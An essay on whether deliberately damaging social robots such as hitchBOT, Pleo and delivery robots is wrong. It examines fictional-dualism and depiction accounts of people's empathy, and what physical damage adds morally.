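# The moral status of damage to social robots and the role of physical embodiment

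## Social robots and the question of damaging them

A social robot is a robot with a physical body that people interact with socially, by talking to it, naming it, petting it and sometimes insulting it. Examples include robotic toy dinosaurs, therapy robots in nursing homes and food-delivery robots on city pavements. People also break these robots, both by accident and on purpose. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists who work on robot ethics ask whether breaking one on purpose differs morally from breaking any other piece of equipment. The usual view is that robots feel nothing, so anyone who calls the act wrong has to explain whom it wrongs.

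### The destruction of hitchBOT

In 2014 two Canadian researchers, Frauke Zeller and David Harris Smith, sent a robot named hitchBOT to hitchhike across Canada. It could hold a simple conversation but could not walk, so it depended on strangers to carry it. It was roughly the size of a five-year-old child, with a plastic bin wrapped in solar panels for a body, pool noodles for limbs, rubber boots and an animated LED face. *How do we feel when a robot dies?* (Fraser, Zeller and colleagues, 2019) reports that it covered more than 10,000 kilometres in 26 days without damage. A twin robot toured Germany and the Netherlands in 2015, then set out across the United States from Marblehead, Massachusetts, on 17 July. On 1 August, in Philadelphia, someone took off its head and limbs and left the remains by the road.

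hitchBOT's makers received a photograph of what was left of the robot. Zeller decided not to publish it because it was upsetting, according to Vice's *A Brief History of Mankind’s Inhumanity Toward Robots*. ZME Science (2015) reported that the makers had no interest in pressing charges. The public reacted more strongly. The World (2015) described people apologising to the robot on behalf of their species, and others calling for revenge. Kariuki (2026) reports in *Elfreth’s Alley Museum celebrates hitchBOT again* that a commemoration at the Philadelphia museum ten years later drew around 550 visitors, and that the museum held another in 2026.

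To measure the reaction, Fraser and colleagues collected 63,632 tweets that mentioned the robot, about 71 percent of them from after its destruction, and counted words that a standard lexicon links to particular emotions. The share of anger words was 4.7 times greater after the destruction than before, disgust words 3.8 times and sadness words 3.6 times. Among the most strongly negative words, "destroyed" was the most common, with 3,061 uses, but "murder" appeared 413 times. Fraser and colleagues conclude that the emotion was too intense for people to have seen the event as mere property damage. That reading is plausible, but the method cannot establish it. Twitter rewards strong language, people say that a battery is "dead" without supposing it ever lived, and counting single words cannot distinguish grief for the robot from annoyance at a spoiled experiment. A minority of tweets celebrated,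 and one expressed personal contempt for the robot, calling it "smug" and saying it deserved to die.

Kate Darling, a legal scholar at the MIT Media Lab who did much to start the legal side of this debate, compares social robots with toasters in *Extending legal protection to social robots* (Darling, 2012). She observes that toasters are made for making toast, while social robots are designed to engage people socially, and that the difference lies in how people perceive them rather than in anything inherent in the machines. Nobody would have held a commemoration for a smashed toaster, as people did for hitchBOT. HitchBOT had a name, a face and a stream of human-written, first-person travel messages. It also needed help to travel, and Darling cites the psychologist Sherry Turkle's finding that looking after a machine that presents itself as dependent creates strong attachments.

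People also grieve over ordinary objects, such as a lost wedding ring or a stolen bicycle. In *A fictional dualism model of social robots*, the philosopher Paula Sweeney (2021) says that grief over a social robot differs in involving empathy. The owner of a lost ring is sad about the ring but does not feel sorry for it, whereas many of hitchBOT's followers felt sorry for hitchBOT, though most of them had never been near it.

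### Two cases in which the damage was allowed

Some of the anger over hitchBOT may have been ordinary anger at vandalism, since the people who took it apart had no right to do so. That explanation does not apply to two other cases.

At the 2013 LIFT13 conference in Geneva, Darling and Hannes Gassert, one of the conference's organisers, ran a workshop with five Pleos, toy robots modelled on baby dinosaurs. A Pleo responds to touch, and when someone lifts it by the tail, a tilt sensor makes it squirm and whimper. Darling (2021) describes what followed in *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?*. About 30 participants, in five groups, played with the robots, named them and dressed them up for a fashion show. After a coffee break, the workshop organisers announced that the Pleos had tried to escape and had to be punished. When the participants would do no more than scold or tap them, the organisers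 uncovered a knife, a hammer and a hatchet.

The participants all refused to destroy their Pleos. One woman had already taken her group's Pleo into her arms, and another participant had removed the batteries from one, explaining sheepishly that this would spare it the pain. The organisers then said that anyone could save their own group's robot by taking a hammer to another group's. One woman agreed, but she stopped in mid-swing, petted the robot and gave up. A man took the hatchet to his own group's Pleo only after the organisers threatened to destroy all five. The participants then observed a half-joking moment of silence. In the discussion afterwards, everyone agreed that the robot was an unfeeling machine, and most thought legal protection for robots would be ridiculous.

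Darling says that the workshop "wasn't science". It had no control group, the organisers spent 45 minutes building up affection for the toys, and the participants could see each other's reactions. Sweeney points out that the word "kill" encourages people to think of the robot as alive. People in such situations also don't always refuse. In a laboratory study by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, which Fraser and colleagues summarise, participants felt guilt and unease about taking a hammer to a robot but apparently all complied. The workshop does show that people can feel uncomfortable about damaging a robot even when they have permission, since the organisers had bought the Pleos to be broken and told everyone that damage was fine.

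The land-mine test goes further, because the robot was meant to be damaged. Mark Tilden, a roboticist known for his toy robots, built a robot about five feet long, shaped like a stick insect, that cleared mines by stepping on them. Each explosion blew off a leg, and the robot carried on with the rest. By Tilden's standards the test was going well. When the robot was dragging itself towards the next mine on its last leg, the Army colonel in charge ordered a stop. According to the *Washington Post*'s account, which Darling quotes, he could not bear the pathos of the "burned, scarred and crippled machine" and called the test inhumane. New Atlas' *The inhumane treatment of robots* (2007) suggested that having seen people injured by real mines had clouded his judgement. That may help to explain his reaction, but it leaves open whether he had a reason to stop the test, since every mine the robot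 set off was one that no soldier would step on.

Not everyone sympathizes with robots, and the same robot can draw both sympathy and abuse. Throughout 2026 Americans kicked, tipped over and beat food-delivery robots, as The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) reports. Three men in Sacramento filmed themselves slamming one onto the pavement, and the video, captioned "Protecting the world from AI", drew nearly 2.5 million views. In Los Angeles a man crouched to look a robot in its LED eyes, told it "You suck" and kicked it again, while a passer-by who had set the same robot back on its wheels three hours earlier tried to stop him. Both people were treating the robot as more than a cart. In Philadelphia, which commemorates hitchBOT, the delivery fleet is expanding despite vandalism and protests, according to Cuffe (2026), in *Philly delivery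 robots expand to Grubhub and Wonder*.

### Which robots are social

Researchers usually use "robot" to mean a machine with a body, sensors that detect its surroundings, and motors or other moving parts that let it respond. In *Social Robots and Society*, Nyholm et al. (2023) define a social robot as one designed to interact with people in interpersonal ways. PARO and Pleo both fit this definition. PARO is a robotic baby seal for use in care settings. It reacts to stroking and voices, and its pet-like form is meant to encourage attachment.

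The Roomba is a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner with no face, and nobody designed it for company. Owners nevertheless name their Roombas, chat to them and feel distressed when they get stuck in a corner. The land-mine robot that distressed the colonel was not meant to be sociable either. In 2012 Darling sketched a legal definition of social robots based on design, but conceded that it might leave out the very robots that people want to protect. Sweeney instead counts any robot that draws a social response, whatever its makers intended. Sweeney's definition is better for judging damage, because the colonel's distress did not depend on what the designer intended. However, it could make a Roomba a social robot in one household and an appliance next door, and a legislator would need a clearer definition.

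Embodiment means having a physical body in the same space as people. A PARO on a patient's lap is embodied, but a chatbot that exists only as text on a screen is not, however well it converses. HitchBOT was a mixed case because the drivers who strapped it into a car seat handled its body, while its tens of thousands of online followers saw messages and photographs.

Anthropomorphism means attributing human or animal feelings, wishes and intentions to something that may have none. A child who says that her teddy bear is sad is anthropomorphising it, and so was the workshop participant who took out the batteries to prevent pain. The participant knew how the toy worked, which suggests that such knowledge alone does not stop people from anthropomorphising.

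Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. When someone holds a dog up by the tail, it yelps because it is in pain. A Pleo robot held the same way also whimpers, but it does so because a sensor has registered the angle of its body, and there is no good evidence that it feels pain.

Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can owe it something. Most people think that a dog has moral status and a car does not, although the car may matter a great deal to its owner. A direct wrong to a robot would be done to the robot itself, which is possible only if the robot has moral status. An indirect wrong is done to people through the robot, just as scratching a car wrongs its owner.

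People do not always make clear which kind of wrong they mean. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of community members' views on robots meant to support wellbeing, reports a worry that a user with a temper might lash out at the robot. The researchers could not tell whether participants thought this wrong in itself or feared that the user would get hurt.

### Damage and harm

Damage is physical injury to an object, such as a cracked shell, a severed cable or a burnt-out motor. An engineer can confirm it without knowing what anyone wants. Harm is a setback to someone's interests, meaning the things they have a stake in, such as health, property, projects or freedom from pain. If a robot has no interests, it can be damaged but not harmed, and any harm from smashing it falls on someone else.

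Damage and harm often occur together and are easily confused, but either can occur without the other. Someone who smashes a discarded Roomba that nobody wants causes damage but perhaps no harm. A thief who takes a patient's PARO and keeps it in perfect condition causes harm without damage. Damage can also serve people's interests, as when the land-mine robot cleared a mine each time it lost a leg. In hitchBOT's case, the damage to its plastic body also caused harm, because the makers lost their experiment and people further along the route lost the chance to meet the robot.

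Harming someone does not always mean wronging them. Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law whose analysis of harm many later writers use, notes that an earthquake or a plague does enormous harm in the ordinary sense. In the usual legal sense, a person suffers harm only when a human being invades an interest, for instance through malice or negligence. If an earthquake knocks a robot off a table, its owner is worse off, but nobody is to blame. Even a deliberate setback may be fair, as when a shopkeeper loses customers to a better shop. A complete charge against someone who breaks a robot therefore has to identify the damage, the person or being whose interests it set back, and why the setback was wrongful.

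People describe damage to robots in words used for harm to living things, such as "hurting" and "killing". Researchers use the term "robot abuse", which *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) defines as actions against robots that resemble aggression between humans. By this definition, shouting insults at a robot is abuse even though it damages nothing, while a technician who dismantles one for recycling damages it without abusing it. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) cites experiments in which people gave visibly damaged robots more moral consideration than intact ones. These findings are evidence about the observers and do not show that the damaged robots had anything to lose.

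The LIFT13 participants were drawn to this confusion even though they knew better. The organisers had told them that damage did not matter, but they hesitated because they were worried about harming the Pleo, which they themselves said was impossible.

### The puzzle and the questions it raises

A reader can weep for a fictional character while knowing that nobody is suffering. Sweeney compares people's responses to social robots with this experience. In her account, which she calls fictional dualism, people project an imagined character onto a mechanical object. But she also recognizes a difference, which is that teenagers who pull the limbs off a robot break a real object, whereas nothing in the world is broken when James Bond is stabbed in the leg in a novel.

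With hitchBOT the two sides came apart in public. The body was beyond repair, yet the character went on posting. "My body was damaged, but I live on back home," ran the message on the makers' website, as DW's *Hitchhiking robot wrecked in Philadelphia* (2015) quotes it. What people mourned was mostly the character, which its writers could continue for as long as they liked, and what the vandal destroyed was the bin, the foam and the electronics. An argument that the act was wrong has to say which of these it concerns, and how the one bears on the other. Someone who has to judge such an act can take the questions in this order:

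1. How far does the act resemble harm to a character in a story, which most people think wrongs nobody?
2. What does it add that a real object is now broken?
3. How much of the reaction, the judge's own included, comes from the robot's having a body?
4. Who owned the robot, and did the owner allow the damage?
5. Was anyone attached to it, and what did that person lose?
6. Does the act make the person who commits it crueller, as Darling suspects it might, or show something about that person's character?
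7. Could the robot itself have been wronged?
8. If the act was wrong, should the law forbid it, and would existing law on property already cover it?

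## Comparing a damaged robot with a harmed fictional character

If smashing a social robot is like killing off a character in a novel, the grief and anger over hitchBOT are no evidence that anyone did wrong. Sweeney's fictional dualism is a detailed attempt to defend this comparison. It first distinguishes two things that people usually treat as one when they talk about "the robot".

### The machine and the character

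Sweeney distinguishes a robot from the character that a person projects onto it, which Sweeney calls the fictional overlay. A Roomba stuck under a sofa has no desire to get out, but its owner may still feel sorry for it because, according to Sweeney, the owner has imagined a character who does. Similarly, a mine-clearing robot felt nothing when it lost a leg, but a colonel who saw the damage imagined a character who was frightened and in pain.

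In Sweeney's account, people who anthropomorphize a machine are making up a character, not classifying the machine as an animal or anything else. People make up characters all the time without being confused, so anthropomorphism need not be a mistake.

People invent more of some characters than of others. The author of a novel establishes a character through actions and dialogue, and the reader can add only details. Sweeney calls this passive character engagement. A child with a teddy bear invents nearly everything about the character, including what it thinks and feels, and the bear provides only its looks. This is active character engagement. Social robots fall in between. Their makers provide a base for the character, sometimes unintentionally. The Roomba moves by itself, for example, and PARO looks, feels and sounds like a small animal. The user then builds a character on that base, much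 as the child does. Most adults are out of practice at this, so they easily lose sight of the difference between the character and the machine. Once the two have merged in someone's imagination, separating them takes effort.

People can still switch between seeing a robot as a character and seeing it as a machine when they need to. A carer can coo at a PARO and later send it for repair. Sweeney wants people to keep this ability because PARO comforts them only if they respond to the character, and remembering that it is a machine keeps them from thinking they owe it anything. Her later book, *Social Robots* (2023), describes attachment to robots as a natural continuation of people's relationship to fiction.

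### The argument from fiction

Sweeney's argument about what people owe to robots has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When people feel empathy for a social robot, they feel it for a fictional character that they have imagined.
2. Empathy for a fictional character gives nobody a duty to protect that character.
3. Therefore, empathy for a social robot gives nobody a duty to protect the robot.

Sweeney supports the claim about fictional characters by pointing to how people treat books and films. A film can make a whole audience cry, yet hardly anyone concludes that the law should stop screenwriters from hurting their characters. Films do carry age ratings, but these are meant to protect children who might watch.

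The claim that empathy for a robot is empathy for a fiction depends on the point that similar feelings can be directed at different things. The colonel might have felt exactly the same if a mine-detection dog had lost a leg, but it would not follow that the dog and the robot had the same moral claim on him. Sweeney adds that the imagined character may not explain the whole reaction, since people also dislike seeing things destroyed.

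The argument gives a reason to distrust empathy as evidence that a robot has moral status, but it does not show that the robot has none. A dog owner who finds a chewed slipper may imagine that the dog is ashamed, and Sweeney herself wonders whether people invent inner lives for animals in this way. Even if the shame is fictional, the dog can suffer and the owner has duties to it. The robot differs because, as far as anyone can tell, it is not sentient. Sweeney accepts that what goes on inside the robot matters, and that future technology might change the answer. Fictional dualism therefore assumes that present robots feel nothing. If that assumption is right, the theory explains why people react as they do, but it cannot also be evidence for the assumption.

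### The paradox of fiction and the charge of sentimentality

It is odd that people feel anything for characters in the first place. In *How can we be moved by the fate of Anna Karenina?* (1975), the philosopher Colin Radford imagined a man who tells a harrowing story about his sister and then admits that he has no sister. The listener's distress normally disappears at that point. Yet readers weep for Anna Karenina while knowing all along that Tolstoy made her up. Philosophers call this the paradox of fiction, and they usually state it as three claims that look true one by one but cannot all be true together:

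- People feel real pity for fictional characters.
- People can pity someone only if they believe that the person exists and is suffering.
- People who read fiction do not believe that its characters exist.

Radford concluded that pity for fictional characters is natural but incoherent. Peter Lamarque, in *How can we fear and pity fictions?* (1981), denied that pity requires belief. On his view, readers respond to a thought, and a vivid thought can move people who do not believe it. For example, someone standing safely behind a railing can shudder at the thought of falling. Kendall Walton argued instead that readers are playing a game of make-believe, and that what they feel in it is not quite ordinary pity.

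*Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* (Rodogno 2016) applies this debate to robot pets. Critics had called the owners of such pets sentimental, meaning roughly that they enjoy a warm feeling that depends on seeing the robot falsely. Rodogno uses the work on fictional emotions to reject the charge. Following Lamarque's answer, such a defence could argue that if a reader can pity Anna Karenina without believing anything false, an owner can be fond of a robot seal without believing anything false either. Rodogno also argues that even if owners were sentimental, their sentimentality would not involve the vices people associate with it. He worries instead that widespread use of substitute companions could deprive people of valuable ways of living that help define who they are.

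If Rodogno is right, someone can be upset at the sight of a smashed robot without being foolish or confused, just as a reader can weep for Anna Karenina without being foolish. Being upset therefore does not show that something wrong has happened.

Kusano's Japanese article *ソーシャルロボット倫理へのフィクション論的アプローチ*, which approaches robot ethics through the philosophy of fiction, turns the puzzle into a "paradox of social robots". Readers know that Anna does not exist, but a robot does exist, so the paradox depends instead on whether users believe it feels anything. Some users may believe it does, and they face no paradox because they pity something they think is suffering.

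Kusano also doubts that Walton's theory of make-believe correctly describes what people do with robots, and suggests that there may instead be an aesthetic norm that people ought to regard robots as fictions. Sweeney comes close to this view when she writes that it is arguably up to society how to categorise robots. Fictional dualism may be sound as advice, but that is not enough to support the argument from fiction, because its first premise is about what people who feel for robots are already doing.

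### Robots as depictions

*Social robots as depictions of social agents* (Clark and Fischer, 2023) argues that people chat with robots they know to be machines because they treat a robot as a depiction, as they would a statue or a puppet. Someone looking at Michelangelo's *David* can think of it as a piece of Carrara marble, as a statue of a man, or as the biblical David preparing to fight Goliath. Asimo, a humanoid robot made by Honda, is likewise a machine of metal and plastic, a figure in the shape of a person, and a character who likes kicking footballs.

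People move between these perspectives quickly. In one exchange that Clark and Fischer analyse, a serving robot called Smooth brought water to three Danish adults and said "Cheers!" in English. One woman lifted her glass and said "Cheers" back. A moment later she was talking to her companions in Danish in front of it, which would have been rude to a human waiter.

Clark and Fischer also distinguish depictions that people watch from those they interact with. At a performance of *Hamlet*, the audience imagine that they are in Denmark, unseen and unable to intervene. With a puppet or a robot, people imagine that the character is in their own surroundings, where they can talk to it and touch it. Such a character can do real things. When Asimo kicks a ball to someone, the character is imaginary but the ball moves. By the same reasoning, a person who kicks Asimo really kicks it, though the pain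 is imaginary.

Several older studies fit this account. In one, 90 children aged 9 to 15 spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60 percent said that Robovie had feelings, yet 89 percent said that a person could sell it. Clark and Fischer think these answers look inconsistent only because "Robovie" can mean either the character, who has feelings, or the machine, which can be sold. Owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, wrote on an online forum that they loved it as one of the family, but three-quarters of the postings also contained words such as "battery" or "computer".

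In another experiment, adults watched a video in which a man either fed and stroked a Pleo or punched it, choked it and banged its head on a table. Those who watched the attack showed more physical arousal and reported more pity for the Pleo and more anger at the man. Clark and Fischer say that viewers pitied the Pleo character and were angry at the man as a character, since an actor was playing him. That may be right about the video, but whoever took off hitchBOT's head in Philadelphia was not playing a part. Even if people pitied hitchBOT as a fictional character, they were angry at a real person for something he or she had really done, and the comparison with novels does not show that this anger was misplaced.

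Clark and Fischer agree with Sweeney that people's feelings concern a character, but disagree about where the character comes from. In their view, a depiction has a maker who intends something by it. Viewers of the *David* are not free to decide what the marble depicts, and a robot's designers similarly help determine its character. In Sweeney's fictional dualism, the user invents most of the character. HitchBOT fits the depiction account better because its writers gave it a voice and kept writing in that voice after its body was gone. The Roomba and the mine-clearing robot fit fictional dualism better because nobody built them to depict anyone. Clark and Fischer deny that a driver who scolds a car that will not start is interacting with a depicted character, and the colonel was probably more like that driver than like someone watching a play.

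### Objections to the depiction account

The journal printed the article together with commentaries from dozens of researchers, many of them critical, and a reply.

The philosophers Jonas Blatter and Eva Weber-Guskar object that fictional emotions normally lead to little action. A viewer frightened by *The Shining* tenses up but does not run out of the cinema. Clark and Fischer expect the same restraint with robots. In their example, a woman who sees a forklift injure a man rushes to help him, but if it hits the robot Asimo, she takes her time and tells the owner. Blatter and Weber-Guskar call this a conjecture and say the evidence suggests otherwise. People have refused to hit robots, and soldiers have risked their lives to save robots they worked with and held funerals for them. Blatter and Weber-Guskar suggest that people can separate the machine from the character in thought but may not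 do so in feeling, especially when the robot is in the room.

Clark and Fischer reply that fiction also moves people to act. Clark, for example, shouts "Watch out!" at characters in crime films. This reply is weak because shouting at a television carries no risk, whereas the soldiers risked their lives. But the soldiers may have valued the robot for the human lives it saved, so they are not a clear counterexample either.

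Alexander Eng, Yam Kai Chi and Kurt Gray go further and deny that people who meet a robot treat it as a depiction. Visitors to a haunted house know that the werewolf is an actor, but they still scream when it chases them. Eng and his co-authors also cite an experiment in which a robotic cat begged people not to switch it off, and people bargained with it and apologised. Clark and Fischer reply that saying people see a robot "as" a real agent already implies that it isn't one. But that reply concerns only what the robot is, while Eng and his co-authors were describing what people take it to be. The apologies do not settle the matter, because a child may also apologise to a doll.

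The psychologists Ori Friedman and Arber Tasimi explain why it is hard to tell whether people regard robots as real agents or are only pretending. People who are pretending usually hold back, as when a child "eats" plastic fruit without biting it. People also hold back with robots, but perhaps only because they regard robots as real agents that matter less than humans. The children's belief that someone could sell Robovie does not prove that they were pretending, because people buy and sell dogs. Friedman and Tasimi think that if people show concern for a robot's welfare for its own sake, and not because of the property or the effect on humans, this suggests that they take it for a real agent. The people who apologised to hitchBOT on behalf of their species may be an example, which would be a problem for both Sweeney's view and Clark and Fischer's. But an online apology does not show whether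 they felt such concern or were playing along.

Byron Reeves, who studies how people respond to media, objects that some reactions are too fast for interpretation. A cinemagoer jumps when a dinosaur appears and only afterwards remembers that it isn't real. Reeves told Stanford News, in *New model seeks to explain how humans interact socially with robots*, that such reactions take milliseconds, whereas words like "appreciation" and "imagination" suggest something slower. Clark and Fischer reply that immersion is continuous, and that readers do not have to decide at every sentence to go on imagining the story. That seems right about a reader in the middle of a novel, but it is less convincing about a passer-by who turns a corner, sees someone kicking a robot and flinches. The passer-by flinches before forming any view of what the robot is, so a judge should give the flinch little weight on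 either side.

### Where the comparison strains

A person who hits a Pleo, a robotic toy dinosaur, makes it whimper, and within the fiction has caused it pain. A reader never causes a character's pain in this way, since Anna Karenina dies in every copy of the novel and throwing the book does nothing to her.

Video game characters are a closer comparison. When a player chooses to shoot a guard, the guard cries out and falls. The designers recorded the cry, but the player caused it. Even so, hardly anyone thinks the player has wronged the guard. Responding to an attack is therefore not enough to make something a victim, and Sweeney's conclusion holds despite this difference between robots and novels.

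The comparison with games does change how the attacker looks, because someone who smashes a robot is more like a player than a member of an audience, and people sometimes think badly of players. A man who ignores the aim of a game and spends an hour tormenting a helpless character may strike his friends as unpleasant, even though the character is no worse off. Whether violent games make people violent is a separate, empirical question. Games also have clear limits. A harmed character is restored when the player restarts the level, and everyone who takes part has chosen to, whereas passers-by who see a man kick a delivery robot have not agreed to join a game.

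Robots also differ from fictional characters in having no settled story. Tolstoy decided what happens to Anna, and readers who disagree can check the novel. If users invent the robot's character, as Sweeney holds, two people can look at the same robot and imagine different characters. The man in Los Angeles who told a delivery robot "You suck" seems to have imagined an obnoxious character, and the passer-by who had set it back on its wheels perhaps imagined one in need of help. The man would then have attacked an innocent in the passer-by's story while giving a pest what it deserved in his own. Examining the robot could not have shown which story was right. An onlooker who says that a man "tortured" a robot may be describing only what the onlooker imagined, and it would be unfair to judge the man by a story he did not share.

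The comparison is weakest for people who believe, rather than imagine, that the robot feels. Sweeney cites Turkle's concern that a robot, unlike a stuffed toy, presents itself to a child as something that can feel. Nathan Caruana and Emily Cross, in their commentary on Clark and Fischer, observe that a puppet has strings and a ventriloquist sits next to the dummy, while the people who control a robot are usually out of sight. They think that young children, elderly people and people with intellectual disabilities may be especially likely to overestimate what a robot can do by itself. Companies make companion robots for these same groups. Sweeney (2023), in *Trusting Social Robots*, acknowledges that engaging with robots inherently involves a façade or deception. Novels don't involve similar deception, because publishers don't hide from readers that Anna is made up.

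Someone who believes that a PARO suffers is like the man's listener before he admits that he has no sister. She pities something she believes is really suffering, so the first premise of Sweeney's argument is false of her. The conclusion still holds, because neither imagining that something suffers nor falsely believing it creates a duty to that thing. But other people may owe the believer something that they would not owe a filmgoer. If a nursing-home resident thinks that her PARO is alive, a visitor who smashes it in front of her cannot excuse himself by saying that its suffering was fictional.

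### Robots that hold a conversation

Many of the robots in this debate say very little. A Pleo whimpers and a PARO coos, and in experiments with talking robots a hidden operator has often supplied the words. In their reply, Clark and Fischer wrote that there was still no computer that people could really talk with. That is no longer true, because a robot that runs on a language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, can keep up a long conversation about whatever its user brings up.

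A robot's ability to converse affects who creates its character. The owner of a Roomba has to imagine nearly all of its character. A robot with a language model can state preferences, refer to last week's conversation and give reasons why nobody should hit it, so its user has less to imagine. This makes its character less like a teddy bear's and more like one in a novel, except that no novelist has chosen its lines. The manufacturer may choose a name and a manner, and the model generates the rest during the conversation.

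Clark and Fischer treat a robot's makers as responsible for what it depicts. In another commentary, Matija Franklin and colleagues object that this works only while the makers can predict what the robot will do, and they cite experiments in which people assigned some blame or praise to autonomous machines themselves. John Carroll, who studies how people use computers, also warned that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could convey self-awareness without necessarily having it. His warning applies more strongly to later models, which are far more fluent.

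A spoken plea is harder to ignore than a whimper, but it may be no better evidence of feeling. Language models learn from human writing, in which people and fictional characters often beg for their lives. A model could therefore produce a moving plea whether or not it feels anything. In that respect the plea is like a line of dialogue in a play. But the listener did not make it up, so fictional dualism describes this case less well than it describes pity for a stuck Roomba.

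The comparison with fiction also applies to only some of what such a robot does. If Asimo's kick is real, as Clark and Fischer say, then a robot that correctly answers a question has really answered it, and one that greets a user by name has really stored the name. A teddy bear only answers and remembers in pretence, whereas the pretence with these robots, if there is any, concerns only wanting and feeling. Sweeney's conclusion still holds if the machine is not sentient, but it then depends almost entirely on that condition, and calling the character fictional adds little support.

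A manufacturer can also run many robots on one model. Sweeney (2023) claims that fictional dualism can identify social robots as distinct persons even when they share a collective mind, presumably because people give them different characters. If so, smashing one of these robots might end a character that mattered to its user while leaving the shared software unchanged.

### Whether the distress fades

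Sweeney also gives onlookers' distress little weight for another reason: she writes that empathy for a damaged robot "does not reasonably" lead to lasting distress. Her comparison with fiction suggests that this is because onlookers know nobody died, as do people who cry at a sad film and soon recover.

The word "reasonably" could mean that the distress does in fact pass quickly, or that anyone still upset a week later is overreacting. Sweeney gives no measurements to support the first reading. The second does not settle the matter, because people can owe some consideration to someone whose distress is excessive. She also limits her discussion to people who have no emotional investment in the robot as its owners, so the claim does not cover a child whose own Pleo someone has broken.

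The evidence so far is thin. The researchers who showed people the Pleo video measured their arousal while they watched and their feelings afterwards, but not how they felt over the following month. The crowd that commemorated hitchBOT ten years on shows that interest in a robot can last, but those visitors may have been fond of it without being distressed, and fans also hold events for fictional characters. Distress at films does not always fade, and some people are still uneasy about a scene they saw as children.

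A good test would randomly assign people to watch a social robot being smashed in front of them, a toaster being smashed in front of them, or a film scene in which a character suffers similar violence. Researchers could then ask after an hour, a week and a month how often the scene came back to mind and whether it still upset people. Comparing the robot and film groups would show whether people respond differently to a damaged robot than to a harmed fictional character, and the toaster group would show how much of the distress comes from seeing any object destroyed.

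The researchers would also have to ask each participant beforehand whether the robot could feel, because fictional dualism predicts that distress will fade quickly only in people who think it cannot. If those who believed it could feel stayed upset and the others recovered, Sweeney would be right about only some onlookers. An ethics committee would probably not let researchers smash a robot in front of young children or people with dementia, who may be the most likely to believe that it feels. Researchers would have to study how these groups react after a robot breaks by accident.

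## What real physical damage adds

Sweeney concedes that the comparison with fiction is incomplete, because teenagers who pull the limbs off a robot break a real object, while a stabbing in a James Bond novel breaks nothing. A Bond film involves a real actor, but viewers can remind themselves that the wound is fake. Even teasing can damage a robot. Sweeney notes that a Roomba trapped in a corner for long enough may overheat.

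It is less clear why physical damage should matter morally if the object feels nothing. Sweeney treats the damage mainly as another cause of distress to onlookers. The philosopher Thomas Pogge (2011), answering a reader's question on the website AskPhilosophers, argues that game characters, lifelike dolls and humanoid robots have no interests, so it makes no difference whether someone shoots them on a screen or stabs them in the real world. Pogge's only objection to punching dolls for fun is that people presumably have better things to do. That objection applies equally to harmless pastimes such as solitaire, so it can't explain why smashing a robot seems worse.

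If robots have no interests, damage cannot wrong them. It could still matter because it wastes something useful or well made, because people dislike seeing things destroyed, or because the attacker performs the same movements as in real violence. Waste is a reason against the act, while the other two mainly help explain how people feel about it.

### Waste

In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that owners should have no special obligations to their robots. But she allows that someone can abuse a robot, just as they can abuse a car, a piano or a couch, by damaging it wastefully. This explains why smashing a working PARO is worse than smashing a worn-out one. HitchBOT's bin and pool noodles were cheap, so the vandal mainly wasted the makers' work and the rest of the trip.

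Immanuel Kant gave a similar reason in lectures that Guyer (1991) quotes in *Kant on Duties Regarding Nature*. He told his students not to destroy things that are still useful, because someone else may need them. He added that they need not consider the thing itself, which makes waste an indirect wrong. Kant later argued that a taste for destroying beautiful lifeless things in nature weakens a feeling that helps people to be moral. He was thinking of crystals and plants, so applying this second reason to a factory-made robot would need further argument.

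Waste cannot fully explain why people find smashing a robot disturbing, because smashing a coffee machine of the same value would be just as wasteful. Whether damage is wasteful also depends on what it achieves. The mine-clearing robot's legs were not wasted, because it lost them clearing mines. Rarity and workmanship can add to the loss. Bryson observes that people disapprove of taking a sledgehammer to a rare car, even when it is legal, and says that a robot that was a unique work of fine art would deserve the same care as other art. Few mass-produced robots would meet that description.

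### The dislike of seeing things destroyed

Sweeney gives the example of a house that is due for demolition. Watching someone break its windows is unpleasant, even though breaking them wastes nothing. Sweeney concludes that such repulsion does not show that an act is immoral, since people are also repelled by someone who talks with their mouth full.

Onlookers may dislike the act because the person broke the windows for fun. In that case they object to the person's attitude, and the broken glass is only evidence of it. Respect for the work that went into the windows probably doesn't explain the dislike, because few people will think badly of the demolition crew for breaking the same windows a week later.

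### Making the movements of violence

Attacking a robot also involves a real physical action, such as swinging a hammer, while reading about a stabbing does not. *Simulating Murder* (Cushman, Gray and colleagues, 2012), which Sweeney cites in a footnote, tested whether people find violent actions unpleasant even when they know that nobody will get hurt. The experiment involved 108 adults aged 18 to 35 in three groups.

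One group performed five pretend attacks. They hit a research assistant's shin with a hammer, though a plastic pipe under a fake trouser leg took the blow. They also smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica handgun in his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a realistic baby doll against a table. A second group watched an experimenter do the same things. A third group performed harmless actions that took similar effort, such as hammering an imaginary nail, smashing a rubber nut with a rock and cutting a cardboard loaf. Before each action, the experimenter stressed that it was pretend, and participants spent a minute thinking about it.

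The researchers measured total peripheral resistance, which is how strongly the blood vessels resist blood flow. It rises when the vessels narrow, a common sign of stress. They calculated it by dividing average blood pressure by the amount of blood the heart pumps per minute and multiplying by 80. The table gives the average change from each person's resting level.

| Group | Before the action | After the action |
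|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend attacks | +75 | +47 |
| Watched pretend attacks | +34 | +10 |
| Performed harmless actions | +29 | −28 |

The difference existed before the first action, when readings averaged 89.8 for people about to attack, 30.7 for people about to watch and 29.9 for the harmless group. However, readings varied widely from person to person, and the researchers excluded 33 participants because of equipment faults, errors and implausible measurements.

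Cushman and colleagues conclude that people's aversion to performing harmful actions goes beyond concern for a victim. Performing the actions was more stressful than watching them, whereas concern alone should have made both equally stressful. A sceptic could answer that people imagine an injury more vividly when they are about to cause it.

The baby doll is the closest match to a robot because no living victim was involved. The researchers measured blood pressure for three actions, including the one with the doll, and found no significant difference between earlier and later actions, though they give no separate figure for the doll. The harmless group also swung a hammer and a rock, so the movement alone cannot explain the stress. The target's resemblance to a person seems to matter. Someone who hits a Pleo with a hammer may therefore feel an aversion that someone hitting a toaster does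 not, partly because the Pleo is shaped like an animal.

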